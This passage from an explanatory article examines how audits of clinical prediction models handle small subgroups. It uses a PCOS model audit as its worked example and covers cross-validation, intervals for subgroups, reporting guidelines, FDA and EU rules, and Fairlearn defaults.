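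Measurement errors near a cutoff can also put patients in the wrong band. A woman who is 160 cm tall reaches a body mass index of 25 at 64 kg, so near that weight a one-kilogram error could move her between the normal and overweight groups. With individual records, an auditor can avoid bands by estimating the probability of a correct prediction as a smooth function of age or weight. The 13 errors in the PCOS audit would support only a very simple curve.

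### Another split

Khan and Tabassum divided their data once and used fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine a computer's random choices. Fixed seeds make a result reproducible, but they don't show how much the result would change with other seeds. Another seed could put different women in the test set, or produce a random forest that classifies borderline patients differently.

If women under 25 were as common in the whole dataset as in the test set, there would be about 65 of them, including about 25 with PCOS. Other random splits would typically put 7 to 19 of these 65 women in the test set, and 1 to 9 of the 25 with PCOS.

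Five-fold cross-validation gives every patient one prediction from a model that wasn't trained on that patient's data. The auditor divides the patients into five parts, trains a model on four and tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set. The number of women under 25 with PCOS used to calculate recall would rise from 5 to about 25. At a recall of 80%, this would cut the standard error from 18 percentage points to 8. Repeating the procedure with new random divisions shows how much the result depends on the split.

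However, the repeats don't add patients. Ten repeats would give 650 predictions for the 65 women under 25. If an auditor treated these as independent, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the models mostly agree about each woman, the correct figure is closer to 5 points, the standard error for one prediction per woman. An auditor should at least average each woman's results before calculating an interval. Even then, the interval is approximate because the training sets overlap.

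Cross-validation trains a new model for each fold, so it also evaluates a way of building models rather than the model a clinic will use. It can't reveal errors that all the records share, or show how the model would perform at another hospital.

### Different models for the same patients

Developers could often have chosen a different model with similar overall performance. The September 2026 study *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* examines how much that choice matters for subgroups. It compares a random forest and a logistic regression, both trained on 39,046 intensive-care admissions to predict death in hospital, by their AUCs in 158 subgroups of a test set with 50,650 admissions. In nine subgroups, the difference in AUC was distinguishable from a preset minimum of 0.05. Eight of the nine consisted of patients with heart diagnoses,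 so they largely contained the same people.

When the study compared every pair among five models, 67 subgroups had at least one pair that differed by more than the minimum. The study had set a limit of 0.02 in overall AUC for models to count as comparable, but only gradient-boosted trees came that close to the random forest. The random forest had an AUC of 0.802, and the logistic regression had 0.753. Most of the largest disagreements were between the random forest and another model, usually one of the weaker ones. Taking the largest of ten pairwise differences also exaggerates the disagreement, just as the best-minus-worst gap does in an ordinary audit.

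The results for small subgroups are especially unreliable. In simulated subgroups of 25 patients with no true difference between the models, the method reported a difference 61% of the time. The study also ranked subgroups by an index that combines model disagreement with the death rate, but this ranking had a correlation of only 0.03 with the AUC differences in separate validation data. This may be partly because the two rankings measure different things, but the result gives no reason to trust the order of the subgroups.

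### Uncertainty from training and from testing

In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models* (November 2026), Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and Riley separate the uncertainty from developing a model from the uncertainty from testing it. They used 1,231 patients, 99 of whom died, to develop a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, and tested it on 1,717 others, 95 of whom died.

They then drew 5,000 alternative versions of the model that were compatible with the development data, and computed each metric for every version on the same test patients. The variance of a metric across these versions is the part of its total variance due to the model. The rest is due to the test set, and equals the average sampling variance for a single version.

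| Metric | Estimate | 95% interval, testing only | 95% interval, both sources | Share due to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (average squared error of the predicted risks) | 0.046 | 0.038 to 0.054 | 0.037 to 0.055 | 12% |
| AUC | 0.78 | 0.73 to 0.83 | 0.72 to 0.84 | 36% |
| Observed deaths ÷ predicted deaths | 0.76 | 0.63 to 0.92 | 0.56 to 1.02 | 57% |
| Calibration slope | 1.13 | 0.91 to 1.34 | 0.67 to 1.58 | 78% |

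The usual interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths excludes 1, which is good evidence that this version of the model overestimates risk. The wider interval includes 1, so a model developed in the same way on other patients might not overestimate risk.

A hospital that wants to know whether an existing model works for its patients can treat the model as fixed and use the narrower interval. The wider interval is more relevant if developers plan to retrain the model, or if an auditor wants to claim that a method such as a random forest generally does worse in some group. The wider interval covers only the uncertainty from the limited number of patients, because Sadatsafavi and colleagues assumed that developers would make the same choices about inputs and methods each time.

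They didn't analyse subgroups, but they point out that a model's predictions are less certain in populations where a poorly estimated predictor is common. A small group contributes few patients to the training data, so its results may change more than those of other groups when developers retrain the model. Khan and Tabassum could check this by training several hundred random forests on resampled training data and testing each on the same 108 women. If most of the forests misclassified the same four women under 25, the low accuracy in this group would not be due to chance in one training run, though it would still be based on only 13 women.

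## What guidelines require and what published audits report

Readers of the PCOS audit have to work out its group sizes themselves. Reporting guidelines cover most of the missing information, but they are voluntary. Binding rules apply mainly to companies and hospitals and contain much less about small groups.

### Reporting guidelines

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* is a checklist for papers that develop or test clinical prediction models. Collins, Moons and colleagues published it in 2024, after two survey rounds with 170 and 200 respondents and a consensus meeting. It replaces a 2015 version and adds subgroups to the item on model performance. Five of its items directly concern small groups.

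| Item | What authors should report | What the PCOS audit reports |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | How they arrived at the study size and why it is sufficient | Nothing |
| 18c | Where to find the study protocol, or that there is none | Nothing |
| 21 | Number of participants and of outcome events in each analysis | 541 women in all and an 80/20 split |
| 23a | Performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups | Subgroup percentages without intervals |
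| 26 | Limitations, such as sample size, and their effect on statistical uncertainty | A single dataset with limited diversity, but nothing about small groups |

Item 21 of the checklist covers group sizes only if each subgroup counts as a separate analysis, which is a natural reading but isn't stated explicitly. No item covers the denominator of precision or the number of comparisons. Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is about reporting and doesn't prescribe methods, so a paper could satisfy item 23a with a Wald interval of 100% to 100% for a subgroup of three obese women.

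A shorter checklist for abstracts includes the number of participants, the number of outcome events and confidence intervals. The abstract of the PCOS audit has none of these.

*Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (2024) lists the STANDING Together programme's 29 recommendations on health datasets and how developers use them. Under these recommendations, developers should name the groups that may be at risk of worse performance before testing a model. They should then report the model's performance for each group with a measure of uncertainty, and compare the groups with one another and with the whole study population. If a group has no data, they should explain why.

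A further recommendation is to look for gaps in groups that nobody named in advance. The two recommendations keep planned comparisons apart from exploratory ones, but neither mentions correcting for multiple comparisons. The exploratory recommendation lists 18 example traits, including age and caste. Splitting patients into two groups by each trait and comparing the groups on three metrics would make 54 comparisons, enough to expect about three false alarms at the 5% level.

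The most useful recommendation for small groups is that developers who are unsure how well a model works for a group should state the clinical implications as a risk and plan how to monitor and reduce it. For women under 25 in the PCOS audit, they would have to say that the model might be wrong more often than right. They would report a wide interval instead of dropping the group because of it. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* describes all this as best practice, which funders and regulators may choose to make mandatory.

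### Official advice and binding rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some clinical AI tools as medical devices. In January 2025 it issued a draft guidance that recommends evaluating the performance of AI-enabled devices in relevant demographic subgroups. The draft also covers what manufacturers should submit to the agency and how they should design, deploy and maintain these devices, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). FDA guidance of this kind is nonbinding (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*).

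FDA gave the final version of the guidance low priority for fiscal year 2026, placing it on the B-list of documents it will publish as resources permit (*CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the priorities for fiscal year 2027.

*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the agency's final guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices. These changes can include retraining, so auditors should state which version of the model each audit table describes.

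Two rules from the US health department are binding. One, issued in 2024 under the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals and other providers that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to find out whether their decision-support tools use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination. The rule doesn't require them to measure performance by group.

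The other rule requires makers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, including measures of validity and fairness, but it doesn't specify which measures. In December 2025 the department proposed dropping this requirement.

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty to report subgroup performance. Under the Act, AI that is part of a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must include its accuracy for the specific groups of people it is meant to be used on. The instructions for users must include performance for such groups "when appropriate". A company could meet both requirements with percentages alone, because the Act sets no minimum group size and doesn't mention confidence intervals.

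Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which most high-risk duties would no longer apply to them directly.

### What reviews of published studies found

Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, searched five databases for studies published from 2014 to 2024. After screening 820 records and following up citations, they included 41 studies that defined or used 62 fairness metrics. Only 18 of the metrics came from work on healthcare. More than half depend on a risk threshold, and only one measures whether the model's decisions benefit patients.

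Most of these metrics come without confidence intervals, and Matos and colleagues list uncertainty and sample size among the gaps in the field. But they reviewed metrics rather than audits, so their study can't show how often authors report group sizes.

They also advise against comparing groups by accuracy, because it treats all errors alike and a flawed model can score higher than a correct one. They consider recall informative only alongside specificity, which is 100% minus the false positive rate. Similarly, they consider precision informative only alongside the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy. These are qualitative judgements, and only one author did the searching and data extraction, but the advice to pair metrics is easy to defend because a model can reach perfect recall by flagging everyone.

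By this standard, the PCOS audit reports one metric it shouldn't, and only one metric from each of two pairs that should be reported together. The recovered counts give the two missing metrics, one of which differs widely between age groups. The model flagged 3 of the 8 healthy women under 25 (38%), but only 2 of the 49 healthy women aged 25 to 35 (4%). Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.017, lower than for any of the 30 comparisons in the published table.

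This is still weak evidence. Adding the false positive rate brings the number of comparisons to 40, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.00125, and someone picked out this comparison only after seeing the counts. But the false positive rate describes the problem in younger women better than accuracy or recall does, since three of the four errors in that group were false positives.

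Matos and colleagues also recommend showing calibration and clinical benefit for each group. Khan and Tabassum write that they included calibration metrics to ensure reliable predictions across subgroups, but they report calibration error and net benefit curves only for the test set as a whole. With five cases among the women under 25, neither measure would have been informative for that group.

One audit that Matos and colleagues describe shows why a table should report the number of patients. Byrd and colleagues used more than 5 million predictions from eight American hospitals to test a commercial model that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Those predictions came from 13,737 patients, an average of more than 360 each. A table that gave only the number of predictions would make a small ethnic group look hundreds of times larger than it was.

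In *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Rountree, Lin and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers that present models, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. They selected the papers from high-impact journals in November 2023. None used a fairness metric such as equalized odds. The researchers had expected the COVID-19 papers to do better, since fairness metrics were already well known when the pandemic began.

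Despite that zero, Rountree and colleagues found it "somewhat common" for papers to compare a measure such as AUC between sexes or races, but they don't say how many did so. They also say that fairness research commonly reports point estimates without intervals. Their sample predates TRIPOD+AI, so it can't show whether the new checklist has changed anything. A separate search in January 2025 found five newer papers that made fairness metrics a core part of their evaluation.

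They partly blame a lack of diverse data. In 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers that recorded race or ethnicity, one group made up more than half of the study population. But a small share of a large dataset can still include many patients. In one of their examples, a British study of more than 9 million patients, over 85% were white or had no recorded ethnicity. The rest could have numbered more than a million, which is plenty for an audit of the larger minority groups.

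Neither review reports in its results how many papers give group sizes or confidence intervals. Of the audits discussed earlier, Pall and colleagues give both for their age groups, while Adekoya and colleagues give neither, nor do Khan and Tabassum. These audits aren't a representative sample, so the overall rate is unknown.

### What the software returns

Software defaults probably explain some of the missing figures. Khan and Tabassum calculated their metrics with MetricFrame, the part of the Fairlearn library that handles subgroup audits. MetricFrame takes the diagnoses, the predictions, each patient's group and a list of metrics, and returns one value of each metric for every group and one for the whole test set. The published PCOS table has the same form as this default output.

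An auditor using Fairlearn can report group sizes and intervals with a few extra words of code. Adding the library's count function to the list of metrics gives the number of patients in each group. MetricFrame calculates intervals only if the auditor sets the number of bootstrap samples and the percentiles to report.

The bootstrap intervals need checking in small groups. MetricFrame draws its samples from the whole test set, so the number of patients in each group varies between samples. In the PCOS test set, about 4.8% of samples would include none of the three obese women whom the model flagged, leaving the group's precision undefined. The precision function in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, returns zero in that case unless the auditor chooses otherwise.

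Precision for obese women would then be 0% in 4.8% of the samples and 100% in all the others. Since 4.8% is more than 2.5%, the interval would run from 0 to 100%. The interval would look suitably wide, but its lower limit would come from a programming convention. The Wilson interval for the same three women runs from 44% to 100%.

MetricFrame can also reduce the results to a single gap, by default the largest group value minus the smallest. Chance tends to inflate this gap. MetricFrame can return the worst group's value too, but Matos and colleagues caution that one small group with a poor result can determine it.

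Other tools have more helpful defaults. The group table in Aequitas, another open-source library, includes the four counts and the group size. The meval toolbox provides Wilson intervals and corrections for multiple comparisons. Scikit-learn's standard classification report lists the number of patients with and without the disease next to precision and recall. If Khan and Tabassum had run that report for each group, readers would have had the denominators for recall.

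Defaults matter more when patients see the results. Khan and Tabassum built a web prototype that shows clinicians and patients how the model performs in relevant subgroups, including by age. A 23-year-old woman who read that the model was 69% accurate at her age would not know that the figure came from 13 women.

### A readable audit table

Khan and Tabassum's row for women under 25 contains only accuracy, precision and recall. A fuller row, based on the reconstructed counts, would look like this.

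| Group | Planned in advance | True pos. | False pos. | False neg. | True neg. | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | Accuracy gap from ages 25–35 | Comparisons in audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25 (13 women) | Not stated | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 69% (42% to 87%) | 57% (25% to 84%) | 80% (38% to 96%) | 38% (14% to 69%) | 22 points (1 to 49), p = 0.054 | 40 |

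The four metrics have Wilson intervals, the gap has a Newcombe interval, and the p-value comes from Fisher's test. The table omits the third decimal of the published figures because 13 women are too few to justify that precision.

The four counts are the most important addition. With the counts for every group, a reader can calculate the percentages and intervals, try a different statistical method, or work out a metric the auditor left out. The counts also show that 5 of the 13 women (38%) had PCOS, compared with 17 of the 66 women aged 25 to 35 (26%). A reader needs to know about this difference before comparing precision.

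Counts don't show how the auditor chose the comparisons, so the row needs two more entries, one for whether the auditor planned the comparisons in advance and one for how many the auditor made. For Khan and Tabassum, the first entry should be "not stated", because they don't say whether they fixed the age bands before seeing the results. An auditor who had done so could write "yes" and cite a dated protocol. The second entry should include any comparisons that the auditor made but left out of the table.

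Publishing such small counts could identify patients, and some hospitals may object to it for that reason. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends releasing only aggregate data when a trait could identify someone. Withholding the counts but publishing the percentages offers little protection, since three decimals were enough to recover every count in the PCOS table. If a group is too small for its counts to be public, its exact percentages should also be withheld, and the table should still list the group and say why its results are missing.
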